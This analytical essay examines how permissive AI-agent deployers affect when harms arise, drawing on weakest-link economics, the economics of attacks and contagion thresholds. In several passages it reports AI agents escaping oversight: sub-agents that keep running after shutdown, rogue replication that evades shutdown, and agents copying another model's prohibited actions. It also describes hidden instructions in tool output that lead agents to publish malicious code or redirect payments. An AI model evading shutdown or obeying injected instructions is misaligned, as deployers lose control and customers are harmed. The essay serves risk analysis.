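Suppose a developer releases a sufficiently capable model in March, and permissive deployers first connect it to an important system in September. An accident involving that system cannot happen before September, however many permissive deployers there were in March. If ten of them have the necessary access and each has 0.5 incidents a year, the expected wait for the first incident is about ten weeks from September. Doubling the number of deployers with access would halve the wait but would not change the earliest possible date.

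An agent needs little skill to cause some accidents, such as deleting a database. Other harms need a model that only a few organisations have at first. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring agents, describes how the company initially restricted access so that defenders could repair their systems. The date of the first such harm depends on when permissive deployers can obtain the model, which may be well after a laboratory has built it.

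Access depends partly on an agent's tools. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 such tools, notes that a model's tendency to misbehave leads to harmful actions only if the agent has the tools to carry them out. Slow adopters can affect the date of the first harm even if they never run an agent themselves. For instance, the startup that hosts appointment records has dangerous access only because several hundred clinics became its customers.

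### When incidents are correlated or rates change

The calculations above treat incidents as independent, but many agents run on the same few models. Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for over 80 per cent of deployments. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) points out that a fault in one provider's model can simultaneously affect every company that deployed it.

Shared faults can delay the permissive group's first incident without reducing its average number of incidents. Suppose that all of the group's incidents come from faults that hit all 100 deployers at once, and that such a fault occurs once every two years on average. Each deployer still averages 0.5 incidents a year, and the group still averages 50, but the expected wait for the group's first incident rises from about a week to two years. If there are also 10,000 cautious firms whose incidents are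 independent, one of them will have the first incident about 95 per cent of the time, although the permissive group will still cause 83 per cent of incidents in the long run.

Reality is probably somewhere between full independence and this extreme. Trout and colleagues note that each provider offers several model families, which fail in different ways, and that most application developers keep a backup provider. A backup provider helps if a model becomes unavailable, but it does not restore records that an agent has already deleted. The same fault would also do far less damage at the bank than at the startup.

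The incident rate can also change over time. The chance of avoiding an incident then depends on the rate added up over the whole period, and the expected wait is no longer one divided by today's rate. Trout and colleagues found that an index of AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while an index of usage grew by about 350 per cent a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80 per cent over the two years, although the number of incidents roughly quadrupled. AI can become safer per use while the wait for the next incident gets shorter. The report acknowledges that the data are noisy, and they cover advanced AI in general, so they are only weak evidence about agents.

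The report also finds signs that the worst incidents are becoming more severe, because capability is improving faster than reliability. It estimates that the length of the tasks agents can complete alone doubles about every four months, which would make last year's accidents a poor guide to next year's. Accident rates probably change soonest among permissive deployers, since they can switch to a new model without months of testing.

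## When security depends on the least careful participant

A permissive deployer can also harm firms that supervise their own agents well, if those firms depend on it. A careful majority can make up for one careless member in some shared systems but not in others, depending on how the members' efforts combine.

### Three ways to combine effort

Economists call protection a public good when everyone in a group benefits from it, whether or not they helped pay for it. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer used Anarchia, an imaginary circular island prone to flooding, to show that such goods can depend on the smallest contribution rather than the total. The blog post *flooding and weak link game* (2012) retells the story with four landowners, each of whom decides how much effort to put into a dyke on their own land. If one builds a low dyke, the whole island floods, however well the other three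 built theirs.

Hirshleifer compared this weakest-link case with two others. In the total-effort case, safety depends on the sum of everyone's contributions, and in the best-shot case only the largest contribution counts. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applies all three to computer systems. If x₁ and x₂ are the efforts of two participants, their combined effort F is as follows:

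| Kind of protection | Combined effort F | Who sets the level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | x₁ + x₂ | The participant with the highest ratio of benefit to cost |
| Weakest link | min(x₁, x₂) | The participant with the lowest ratio |
| Best shot | max(x₁, x₂) | The participant with the highest ratio |

The last column follows from each participant's incentives. Participant i receives a benefit vᵢ if the system works and bears a cost cᵢ for each unit of effort, so it chooses xᵢ to maximise P(F)vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ, where P(F) is the probability that the system works. In the total-effort case, the participant with the highest ratio of v to c adds effort until another unit is no longer worth the cost. The others then have no reason to contribute anything. In the weakest-link case, any effort above the minimum is wasted, so everyone matches the participant who has the least reason to be careful.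 Everyone could also settle on a lower level, even zero, because nobody gains by raising their effort alone. Varian considers the highest of these levels the most likely, since everyone prefers it.

Suppose a system works with probability P(F) = 1 − e^(−F), where F is effort, and the ratio of benefit to cost is 100 for a bank and 2 for a startup. A participant with ratio r wants the system to work with probability 1 − 1/r. If reliability depends on total effort, the bank does all the work and the system is 99 per cent reliable. If reliability depends on the least careful participant, it is 50 per cent, and the bank is no more careful than the startup because extra care would achieve nothing. If a third firm joins with a ratio of 1.25, reliability stays at 99 per cent in the first case but falls to 20 per cent in the second.

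Varian finds the same pattern in larger groups. As participants with varying costs join, total-effort systems become more reliable and weakest-link systems become less reliable. If all participants are identical, adding more of them doesn't change the reliability of either system. Variety, rather than size, therefore harms a weakest-link system. Adding one careless startup might make it less reliable, even though adding a thousand banks with the same ratio would not.

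In the weakest-link case, a participant who slacks lowers its own protection too, so it is probably not free-riding on the others. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, confirmed in experiments that people free-ride least in weakest-link groups and most in best-shot groups. A startup that neglects a shared defence more likely has little to lose or finds care expensive.

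### The chance that everyone is careful

A large enough group will almost certainly contain a careless person, even if most people in it are careful. Suppose each participant is careful with probability 0.99, independently of the rest. The chance that everyone is careful is 37 per cent in a group of 100 (0.99^100) and 0.7 per cent in a group of 500 (0.99^500). For a group of 500 to have even a 50 per cent chance of everyone being careful, each participant would have to be careful with probability 0.9986.

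The calculation gives the chance that a weak link exists. This is the chance of failure only if one weak link is enough to bring the system down, and engineers try to build systems where it isn't. *weakest link fallacy* gives the example of payment cards. A criminal may abuse one card, but the operator then blacklists its number, and card readers everywhere refuse it. If each careless participant had only a one in ten chance of bringing the system down, a group of 500 would avoid failure 61 per cent of the time.

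In many real systems, the smallest contribution matters most but the others still count. Economists call these "weaker-link" goods. *Transnational public goods* (Arce and Sandler, 2001) includes dyke building and the control of computer viruses among its examples, so even the original flood-wall story may be less extreme than Hirshleifer made it.

### How one firm's neglect spreads to others

Careful firms may also become careless because their neighbours are. Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, explain this with two airlines deciding whether to screen baggage. Screening finds bombs in bags checked in with the airline itself, but almost no airline screens bags that arrive from another carrier. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 travelled from Malta to the plane through Frankfurt and London, and nobody inspected the bag at either airport.

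An airline that doesn't screen bags has probability p of losing a plane to a bag it checked in itself, and probability q of passing a bomb to the other airline. A loss costs L, and screening costs c. Kunreuther and Heal assume that a second explosion would add nothing to the damage. Screening therefore saves an airline pL if the other airline screens, but only pL(1 − q) if it doesn't, because with probability q the loss would have happened anyway.

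They use deliberately large numbers to illustrate this: p = 0.2, q = 0.1, L = 1,000 and c = 185. One airline's expected costs are then:

| | The other airline screens | The other airline does not |
|---|---|---|
| This airline screens | 185 | 285 |
| This airline does not | 200 | 280 |

Each airline does best by copying the other. Each pays 185 if both screen and expects to lose 280 if neither does. But an airline that starts screening alone raises its own costs from 280 to 285, so both can continue not screening even though it would be cheaper for each if they both screened.

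This happens only if screening costs between 180 and 200. Below that range, an airline will screen whatever the other does, and above it, neither will. So one careless airline changes the other's decision only when that decision was already close.

The effect can be much stronger in a large group, depending on how harm spreads. A bomb explodes only once, so as the number of unscreened airlines grows, each becomes less likely to receive it, and the value of screening stays at about 181. But a computer virus can infect every machine on a network. If the other n − 1 computers are all unprotected, protecting one's own is worth pL(1 − q)^(n−1). With the same numbers, that is about 77 in a network of ten computers and about 1 in a network of 50.

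A few participants can also tip a whole group into taking precautions. In *Algorithms for Interdependent Security Games*, Kearns and Ortiz simulated 122 airlines, using about 35,000 real reservations to estimate how often bags moved between them. The smaller airlines quickly settled on screening. The 13 busiest settled on not screening, because they received so many bags from others that their own precautions did little to reduce their risk. When the simulation forced the three busiest to screen, all the rest eventually did too. In a more general version of the model, Heal and Kunreuther show that the smallest group able to tip the others is also the cheapest to win over.

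Kearns and Ortiz chose the costs and risks arbitrarily, so we can't use the simulation to predict how real airlines would behave. Still, it suggests that the least careful participant in a connected system could be a large firm, not just a small startup, if the firm receives so much risk from its partners that its own care seems pointless.

### What agents share

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, apply this reasoning to AI agents. In their model, firms that can pass harm to one another spend too little on prevention, and the shortfall grows the further the harm can spread. Their numbers are illustrative, so the size of the shortfall is unknown. How well the models fit also depends on what the agents have in common.

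Shared software packages come close to the weakest-link case. Suppose the volunteer who maintains a popular package lets an agent publish updates with auto-approve turned on, and an attacker tricks the agent into adding malicious code. Every firm that installs the update will run that code, and one firm's infection does not make another's less likely. A product built from 500 packages depends on the care of every maintainer, which makes the 0.7 per cent figure relevant. But detection is a best-shot problem, because one expert who spots the bad update and publishes a warning can protect everyone who has not yet installed it. A cautious firm can benefit from such warnings by waiting a week before it installs anything new.

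Who is harmed by a leaked credential depends largely on how the system's owner issues credentials. If ten firms' agents all use one master key to a supplier's database, the security of all ten depends on the firm that guards the key least carefully. If each firm has its own key that opens only its own records, a leak mostly harms the firm that caused it, even if the firms are just as careless.

Harm from suppliers passes in one direction, from supplier to customer. The startup that hosts the clinics' appointment records can lose them no matter how strictly the clinics supervise their own agents. How careful the startup is depends on what it would lose, which may be far less than the clinics would. Tipping is unlikely here because a clinic that becomes more careful doesn't change the startup's incentives. The clinic can still protect itself by keeping its own copy of the records.

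Communication channels are the closest match to airline baggage. An attacker who takes over a supplier's agent could use it to ask a customer's agent to send future payments to a new bank account. The customer may have excellent defences against direct attack, but this request comes from a trusted partner. Nagaraj and Lee treat such persuasion as a second route for contagion, alongside the technical one. In their model, separating the firms' computer networks is not enough to contain an outbreak that can also spread through what agents tell each other.

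Such an outbreak may still be limited if each agent deals with only a few others. Kunreuther and Heal make a similar point about fires in apartment buildings, which usually reach only the nearest floors. In the example above, reducing the number of unprotected neighbours from 49 to five would raise the value of protecting oneself from 1 to about 118.

A firm can also check what it receives. Unlike other airlines, El Al screened transferred bags. A customer could similarly require a person to confirm any change of bank details by telephone, no matter whose agent requested it. This costs more than trusting partners, but it makes the firm's safety depend much less on how they run their agents.

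Adding more safeguards of the same kind may not help much. Nagaraj and Lee give the example of five monitoring programs that all read the same activity log. The fifth adds almost nothing, because one forged log can defeat all five. Although the monitors look like a total-effort defence, their protection depends on that log.

Some permissive deployers add to the total number of accidents without making anyone else less safe. For example, a hobbyist may let an agent run without restrictions on a laptop that holds no one else's data or keys. If nobody installs the hobbyist's code and the agent cannot send messages, its mistakes affect only that laptop.

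A permissive deployer might even make others safer. Kunreuther and Heal describe how a visible burglar alarm sends thieves to other houses. If a thief picks one of 100 houses at random, each has a 1 per cent chance of being burgled. If 90 houses have alarms and the thief avoids them, each of the other ten has a 10 per cent chance. Attackers who can recognise careful firms may likewise turn to permissive deployers, which helps the careful firms as long as the permissive ones have no access to them.

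### Why most weak targets escape

A single weak defence does not always lead to harm. Herley (2016) notes in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that most people ignore most security precautions and yet escape regular harm. Attackers are too few to target everyone. With two billion users online, even two million criminals would face a thousand potential victims each.

Criminals who want money also have to make a profit on average, after paying for failed attempts. Herley thinks cost is their main constraint, and that people underestimate it because they think only about breaking in. An attacker must first find a victim worth attacking. Suppose one user in 10,000 is worth the trouble and the attacker must succeed in one attempt in 20 to make a profit. The attacker then needs a visible sign that is 500 times as common among profitable victims as among the rest.

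Turning access into money is difficult too. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves rely on "money mules", people who receive the stolen money and send it on by a method that banks cannot reverse. A thief can use each mule only once or twice. Spam also earns little. A network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently made its owners $2.7 million.

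Attackers can avoid searching for victims by attacking everyone, as they do with mass phishing emails. But their profit then depends on the share of all deployers that are vulnerable, so the average matters again. Suppose an attempt costs $10 and earns $5,000 if it succeeds, so one attempt in 500 must succeed for the attacker to break even. If only 100 permissive deployers are vulnerable, and attackers can't tell them apart from the others, the attack is profitable among 10,000 deployers but not among 100,000. Cautious firms that adopt agents would then protect the permissive ones by making them harder to find.

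This is a serious objection to using the weakest-link model for crime. A permissive deployer may be easy to attack for years before anyone finds it worthwhile.

### Accidents and cheaper attacks

The objection is much weaker for accidents. Herley's argument covers only criminals who want money, but an agent can delete its owner's database by mistake whether or not anyone profits. So the fact that most careless people escape attack is not evidence that permissive deployers are safe from their own agents.

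But accidents only partly restore the weakest-link model. Nobody steers an accident towards better-protected firms, so most accidents just add to the total damage. An accident becomes a weakest-link failure when it spreads to other firms, as when a maintainer's agent publishes a broken update to a package that thousands of firms use. Nagaraj and Lee treat an accidental bad update as a common shock, which hits all the connected firms at once.

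Automation challenges Herley's argument more directly, because he accepts that nobody could safely neglect any defence if attacks cost nothing. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argue that language models are lowering the cost of attacks. They calculate the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and building an exploit. A program with 10,000 users has a thousandth as many potential victims as one with ten million, but attacking it costs more than a thousandth as much, so criminals have had little reason to do it. If a model can find simple flaws cheaply, small programs become worth attacking, and a small startup can no longer rely on being obscure.

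Models can also help attackers choose victims and make them pay. Carlini and colleagues tested this on half a million emails from the energy company Enron. A conventional tool found about 300 passwords, and almost a third of its results were false alarms. A language model found over 600, with fewer than 5 per cent false alarms. The model cost $60 to $100 to run, compared with $1.50 for the conventional tool. The researchers conceded that some of their attacks were still too expensive to use widely, but they expected prices to keep falling.

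Later that year, *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) described a prototype in which a language model carries out an extortion attack from start to finish for about $0.70 a run. If that were the full cost of an attempt in the example above, the attack would break even with one success in about 7,000 attempts instead of one in 500. It would be profitable even in the population of 100,000 deployers, so the cautious majority would no longer protect the permissive minority.

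The $0.70 covers only the use of the AI model. The attacker also has to get into the victim's system and collect the money, so the real cost is higher. Even so, Varian's analysis of attackers suggests that a moderate fall in costs could have a large effect. In his analysis, the attacker gives up entirely if the defender has the lower ratio of cost to benefit. If cheaper tools give the attacker the lower ratio, the defender has to make the greatest effort it can, and the attacker keeps attacking.

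Unreliable models are less of a problem for criminals than for ordinary firms. Carlini and colleagues point out that if 10 per cent of attempts fail because the model reported a flaw that did not exist, the attacker loses only about 10 per cent of the value. A bank could not accept that error rate in its payments. They also assumed that models were worse than human experts at finding flaws, but Claude Mythos Preview made that doubtful within a year.

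Automation therefore weakens Herley's objection considerably, though more for some crimes than others. A model that writes better attacks does not make it easier to recruit money mules. Extortion avoids that problem because the victim chooses to pay, and it works best against someone who holds data that other people care about. So the startup with the clinics' records is a much more attractive target than the hobbyist with the laptop, even if both supervise their agents equally badly.

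## Which risks grow with total use and which need one permissive deployer

The habits of ordinary firms strongly affect some harms from AI agents and barely affect others. We can sort these harms by imagining two separate changes to a population of deployers.

Suppose one deployer becomes more permissive while total use stays the same. For instance, one firm in 10,000 turns on auto-approve and gives its agent production credentials, but the agent does no more work than before. Alternatively, from the same starting point, total use could double as more typical firms adopt agents, with the most permissive deployer unchanged. The harm depends on the permissive minority if the first change raises expected damage more, and on ordinary adoption if the second does.

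The firms added in the sorting test have to be typical, because a random sample of new deployers would include permissive ones. Typical firms also have some accidents, so doubling their number usually raises expected damage a little. The test shows which change matters more, but the other may still have some effect.

### Harms that follow total use

Job displacement grows with total use. If agents drafted most replies in banks' complaints departments, the banks would need fewer clerks even with a clerk checking every draft, and if twice as many banks did this, roughly twice as many jobs would be lost. A single bank that stopped checking drafts could cut more of its own staff, but the national total would barely change. The average level of supervision still matters, because a firm saves little labour if checking a reply takes as long as writing one.

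The overloading of institutions also grows with total use. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, collected 84 cases in which officials or other reputable sources attributed a surge in demand for a government service to AI. Some German social courts, for example, largely blamed AI-generated claims for a 55 per cent rise in their caseload in 2025. Some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. In almost all of the 84 cases, people used a language model to write the text and handled the rest of the process themselves, mostly in good faith. The courts would have had the extra work even if every claimant had read and approved every word.

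The data cannot show how much of each surge AI caused. Some surges began before the release of ChatGPT, and the researchers included only cases that somebody had already linked to AI. The strain has also been moderate so far. Governments can respond quickly with fees or limits on submissions, although these may keep out people with genuine claims.

The potential harm from dependence on one model also grows with total use, because a faulty update harms every firm that relies on the model, while one customer's permissions affect mainly that customer's loss. Doubling total use increases the harm from a faulty update if some of the new firms choose the same provider, but it doesn't make such an update more likely or make one happen sooner.

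The common cause can also be non-technical. Trout and colleagues point out that a provider may withdraw a widely used model, or a single court ruling may expand the liability of many deployers at once. Insurers already treat such shared losses differently from one customer's large loss. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* quotes the insurance broker Aon as saying that insurers may be able to absorb the single loss but cannot easily price losses that reach many customers through the same AI provider.

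If a provider goes offline, its customers' agents all stop, whatever they were deciding. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that using one algorithm for all decisions of a certain type raises the risk of systemic exclusion, in which the same people lose out everywhere. They also warn against a quick analogy with planting a single crop. Their argument is about decisions and doesn't cover outages.

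### Harms that one deployer can cause

The sorting test gives the opposite result for a destroyed database. If the startup that hosts the clinics' appointment records turns on auto-approve, the clinics are immediately more likely to lose those records. A thousand more banks running read-only pilots would not change that risk. The same is true of a large leak if one deployer holds the data.

An agent can also keep running after its owner has tried to stop it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes a simple case. A coordinating agent splits a job among several sub-agents. The owner then shuts down the coordinator, but the shutdown doesn't reach the sub-agents, so they keep running unmonitored. A deployer could prevent or contain this by making shutdowns reach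 sub-agents, giving each one a time limit and capping their number. A single deployer who does none of these things can cause the problem.

In a more serious version, rogue replication in the framework's terms, an agent copies itself, obtains its own computing power and evades shutdown. One deployer could again be enough to cause this, but only with a much more capable model.

### Harms that pass from agent to agent

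Other harms arise only when permissive deployers are common enough. In AI Village, a public experiment that Reid and colleagues describe, one agent invented a contact list of 93 people and another created an empty file with a matching name. Four agents then spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. No attacker was involved, but one might use the same route to spread an instruction to send out passwords.

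Whether such a harm spreads depends on how many others each affected agent goes on to affect. Suppose each affected agent contacts k others before its owner corrects it, a share p of those are permissive, and each contact with a permissive agent transmits the harm with probability q. If cautious agents are immune, an affected agent affects kpq others on average. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) adapts the same reasoning from models of epidemics. It multiplies the expected number of handoffs by the probability that a recipient adopts the unsafe behaviour, which is pq here.

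The first agent leads to an average of kpq new cases, those lead to (kpq)² more, and so on. If kpq is below 1, each round is smaller than the last, and the expected total is 1/(1 − kpq). At 0.8, for example, that is five agents, including the first. Above 1, the rounds get larger until the harm runs out of new agents to reach. At 1.2, the fiftieth round would contain about 9,100 agents on average. Spread therefore requires:

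kpq > 1, or equivalently p > 1/(kq)

If q is 0.1 and each affected agent contacts 20 others, more than 50 per cent of those others must be permissive. If it contacts 200, the threshold falls to 5 per cent. In both cases, each affected agent must contact more than ten permissive agents.

The number of contacts depends partly on supervision. An agent that contacts ten others a day will reach 20 if its owner notices the problem after two days, but 200 if the owner takes 20 days. Permissive deployers may therefore contribute more to spread, both because their agents are easier to affect and because the deployers take longer to notice problems.

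Neither change in the sorting test reliably raises the risk of spread. Suppose there are 1,000 deployers, 60 per cent of them permissive, with one agent each, and that k is 20 and q is 0.1. Then kpq is 1.2, and one more permissive deployer raises it by only 0.002. Adding 1,000 cautious deployers halves the permissive share to 30 per cent. If each agent still contacts 20 others, kpq falls to 0.6 and the harm dies out, but if each contacts 40, kpq stays at 1.2.

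Total use still affects how often outbreaks begin. Wu and colleagues note that even if agents rarely misbehave on their own, a large population working continuously has many opportunities to do so. Most outbreaks just above the threshold die out by chance. In the example with kpq at 1.2, about two thirds would die out, but ten separate starts would give a 98 per cent chance of at least one large outbreak.

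### What the threshold leaves out

The formula assumes that every contact is with a new agent and that the supply of new agents never runs out. Real agents often deal with the same partners repeatedly, which slows the spread. The formula also assumes that permissive and cautious agents mix at random. Permissive deployers might make up 2 per cent of all deployers but 80 per cent of the contacts on a hobbyist forum. With k at 20 and q at 0.1, kpq on the forum would be 1.6, so a harm could spread there even though the average kpq across all deployers would be far below the threshold.

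Agents also differ in how many others they contact. Suppose 99 in 100 agents have ten contacts each and the other has 1,000, for an average of about 20. An outbreak tends to reach the busy agents early and then spread widely from them. If the busy agents receive as many messages as they send and are as likely as the rest to be permissive, the threshold falls from 50 per cent to about 2 per cent. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a paper on the security of AI trading systems, describes research on computer viruses in which the threshold falls towards zero in scale-free networks, where a few members have an enormous number of connections. One permissive deployer with a very well-connected agent could then matter far more than the simple formula suggests.

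The probability of transmission, q, is also uncertain. Wu and colleagues tested four model set-ups on 20 scenarios. The agents took a prohibited action in 0 to 5 per cent of normal tasks, but in 40 to 95 per cent of tasks where they took over work in which another model had already begun the misconduct. If q were 0.4, the threshold with 20 contacts would fall from 50 per cent to 12.5 per cent. But the researchers presented the misconduct as the agent's own earlier work, which is probably more persuasive than a message from a stranger. They also did not test whether the affected agents would pass the misconduct on to others.

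Finally, a harm can reach many agents directly from one source. Suppose 10,000 agents use the same online tool, 5 per cent of them are permissive, and an attacker hides an instruction in the tool's output. With q at 0.1, about 50 agents will follow it. If each contacts 20 others, kpq is only 0.1 and the harm will hardly spread further, but it has already reached those 50 agents' deployers. If the attacker got in because the tool's maintainer ran an agent carelessly, one permissive deployer was enough to start the harm.

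### How the groups compare with other classifications

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) divides the risks into accidents, misuse and structure. A change in one person's behaviour could greatly reduce the chance of harm from the first two. A more careful engineer might prevent an accident, and a change in a criminal's motives or access might prevent misuse. A structural risk would stay about the same after such a change, because it comes from shared incentives and surroundings. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare it to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off.

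This largely agrees with the sorting test. If a careless deployer's agent destroys a database, that is an accident, while Zwetsloot and Dafoe count job displacement as structural. But structural risks do not always grow with total use. One of their examples is AI that helps a state find its rivals' missile submarines, which could pressure those rivals to escalate first in a crisis. A few militaries could create that danger even if no ordinary firm used agents, so it fits none of the three groups here.

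Accidents can also have structural causes. Before Uber's fatal self-driving crash in 2018, the car detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. More caution at Uber alone could have prevented that death, so it is a single-deployer harm under the sorting test. But the test doesn't account for the same pressures, which might lead another company to make the same choice.

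Reid and colleagues classify systems by who governs the agents in them. One organisation may govern them all, several may share an agreed set of rules, or the agents may meet in an open environment where nobody is in charge. The classification helps a firm see which controls it can apply itself, but does not show how many permissive deployers a harm requires. For example, a single deployer can start both abandoned sub-agents, a problem within one organisation, and rogue replication, a problem in open environments. Reliance on the same model is a risk factor in all three settings.

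The Australian framework supports separating harms that grow with total use from other harms. It leaves out effects on society that build up through widespread adoption without any single failure causing them, such as a gradual loss of human control over institutions. Reid and colleagues note that each step in such a process can look reasonable and well controlled.

### Harms that fit more than one group

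Many small errors can add up to a large loss. Suppose 100,000 deployers each lose $200 a year to their agents' minor mistakes, or $20 million in total. Doubling use would add another $20 million, while a thousandfold rise in one deployer's losses would add only about 1 per cent, so the harm grows with total use. But if 1,000 permissive deployers each lost $200,000, together they would lose about ten times as much as the other 99,000, even though each would account for only about 0.1 per cent of the total.

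Some errors cancel out instead of adding up. If one trading agent values a share too highly and another values it too low, their orders may leave the price about right. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, show when this fails. If N agents have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is:

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

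Adding agents shrinks the first term towards zero but doesn't change the second. In an experiment with seven models, the second term was about half the variance of a single model, so even an unlimited number of agents would have removed only about half of that variance. More capable models also tended to have more closely correlated errors.

Ross and colleagues then simulated a market in which AI traders replaced traders who bought and sold at random. With accurate information, more AI traders brought the price closer to the asset's true value. When every AI trader read commentary claiming that the true value was 25 to 30 per cent too high, the pricing error grew with their share of the market and reached five to seven times the baseline. The test was deliberately severe, because each market used only one AI model and all its agents read the same false claims in every round. Greater total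 use can therefore reduce or increase the harm from trading agents, depending on what they have in common, whereas one firm's loss from deleted records never cancels another's.

A single deployer can also overload an institution. A few of the cases Schmitz and colleagues found were organised campaigns, including mass requests for government information and mass challenges to voter registrations. An office that can handle 1,000 requests a month is overloaded whether 5,000 people send one each or one campaign sends 5,000. Identity checks and a per-person limit could stop the campaign but would do little to reduce requests from 5,000 separate people.

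### Which date each kind of harm affects

The three groups have different effects on the three dates from the opening section.

| Kind of harm | What raises it most | First notable harm | First severe harm | Sustained harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total-use harm, such as job displacement, dependence on one model or overloaded institutions | More use by ordinary people and firms | Unlikely to come first, because early effects are hard to separate from other changes | Possible if a widely used model fails | Main influence on the date |
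| Single-deployer harm, such as a destroyed database, a large leak or an agent that its owner cannot stop | One deployer's permissions and access | Main influence on the date | Possible as soon as a permissive deployer has dangerous access | Adds to the total, especially if there are many such deployers |
| Harm that passes between agents | The number of permissive agents that each affected agent reaches | Possible even below the threshold, through a small outbreak | Possible above the threshold if the affected agents have dangerous access | Requires repeated or lasting outbreaks |

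Adoption surveys are little help in predicting when a severe outbreak will happen, because that depends on connections between agents. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of companies in 2026 and found that they rarely connected agents to one another by design, except through coding tools that start their own sub-agents. If that is typical, most firms' agents have few connections to other agents, and an outbreak would probably die out among them.

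Agents on the open internet may have many more contacts. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, an average of nearly 90 each. One careless owner could add dozens of permissive agents at once, and a single post could reach many others. Hobbyists' agents could therefore cross the threshold first, while most firms' agents are still too isolated to spread anything.

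## How permissive agent users are

The examples so far used invented numbers for how many deployers are permissive and how much freedom they give their agents. The best real measurements come from Anthropic, because it can follow people's use of its coding agent, Claude Code, through entire sessions.

### Longer turns

The company's study, published in February 2026, used two sources of data. The first was a random sample of 998,481 actions by agents that business customers had built on its models. The sample covered thousands of customers but showed each action in isolation. The second was Claude Code, where the researchers could study whole sessions, though almost all of them involved software. To protect privacy, the researchers had a model classify the activity instead of reading it themselves.

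Independence in Claude Code was measured by the length of a turn, the time from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the median turn stayed at about 45 seconds, and nearly every other percentile below the 99th was also stable. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

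The longest turns grew steadily, without jumps when new models came out. Anthropic infers that the growth came not only from better models but also from experienced users learning to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious work. In a similar trend among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

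After mid-January the 99.9th percentile fell back to about 42 minutes, according to the study. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and people returning from holiday may have switched from hobby projects to more tightly defined work. Rapid growth can distort an extreme percentile as well as an average, so the new users alone could have lowered the figure even if no existing user became more cautious. If the newcomers took as many turns as the established users but never a very long one, the longest 0.1% of all turns would be the longest 0.2% of the established users' turns. The published figure would then fall to what had been the established users' 99.8th percentile.

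### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

A long turn is weak evidence of permissiveness, since an agent may spend 45 minutes running tests that can't damage anything. Use of auto-approve is more direct evidence. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, rising to more than 40 per cent by the 750th session. Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default, so these users chose to change the setting.

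The company interprets the rise as trust building gradually, but part of it may be because the heaviest users were unusually permissive from the start. The figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out had averaged at least about five a day.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. A new user who checks every action in advance rarely needs to step in later, whereas an experienced user lets the agent run and stops it when something looks wrong. Approving actions is only one way to supervise an agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, cites interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues that identified four forms of oversight: setting limits beforehand,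 planning jointly with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the results. A developer can safely turn approvals off if the agent works on a copy of the database and the developer reads its changes before releasing them, but the startup founders who leave an agent running overnight on the live system have neither protection.

Delegation can also increase with skill. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April, found that people usually decided what to do and left most decisions about how to do it to the agent. The agent did more work per instruction when the person knew more about the subject.

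Still, the interruptions are only partly reassuring. In the February study, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in only 32 per cent of them, while 17 per cent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others happened because the user already had enough help or wanted to take the next step alone. The 9 per cent is also an average. If half of experienced users interrupted 18 per cent of turns and the other half never interrupted, the average would be the same, and the second half could include everyone who used auto-approve.

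Some of the checking depends on the agent stopping to ask questions, which helps only if someone is there to answer. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it.

Business customers' agents had less human involvement on harder tasks. A person seemed to be involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on complex ones. Anthropic treats these figures as upper limits because its classifier sometimes detected a person where there was none, although the figures exclude any checking done afterwards.

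### What an approval is worth

The closest later figures are in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a product announcement from August. It gives no new turn lengths, but it reports that 25 per cent of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. That is within the range of the February figures, and the two posts may not count the same thing, so the comparison doesn't show a trend. By June, however, 49.5 per cent of people who used Claude Code from the command line had written at least one standing rule that let it run certain commands without asking, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules were broad, such as permission to run any Python program.

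When the agent asked for permission, users approved 97 per cent of its requests. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate could be reasonable. But users rejected 39 per cent of the agent's plans, which suggests that they read plans more carefully than individual commands.

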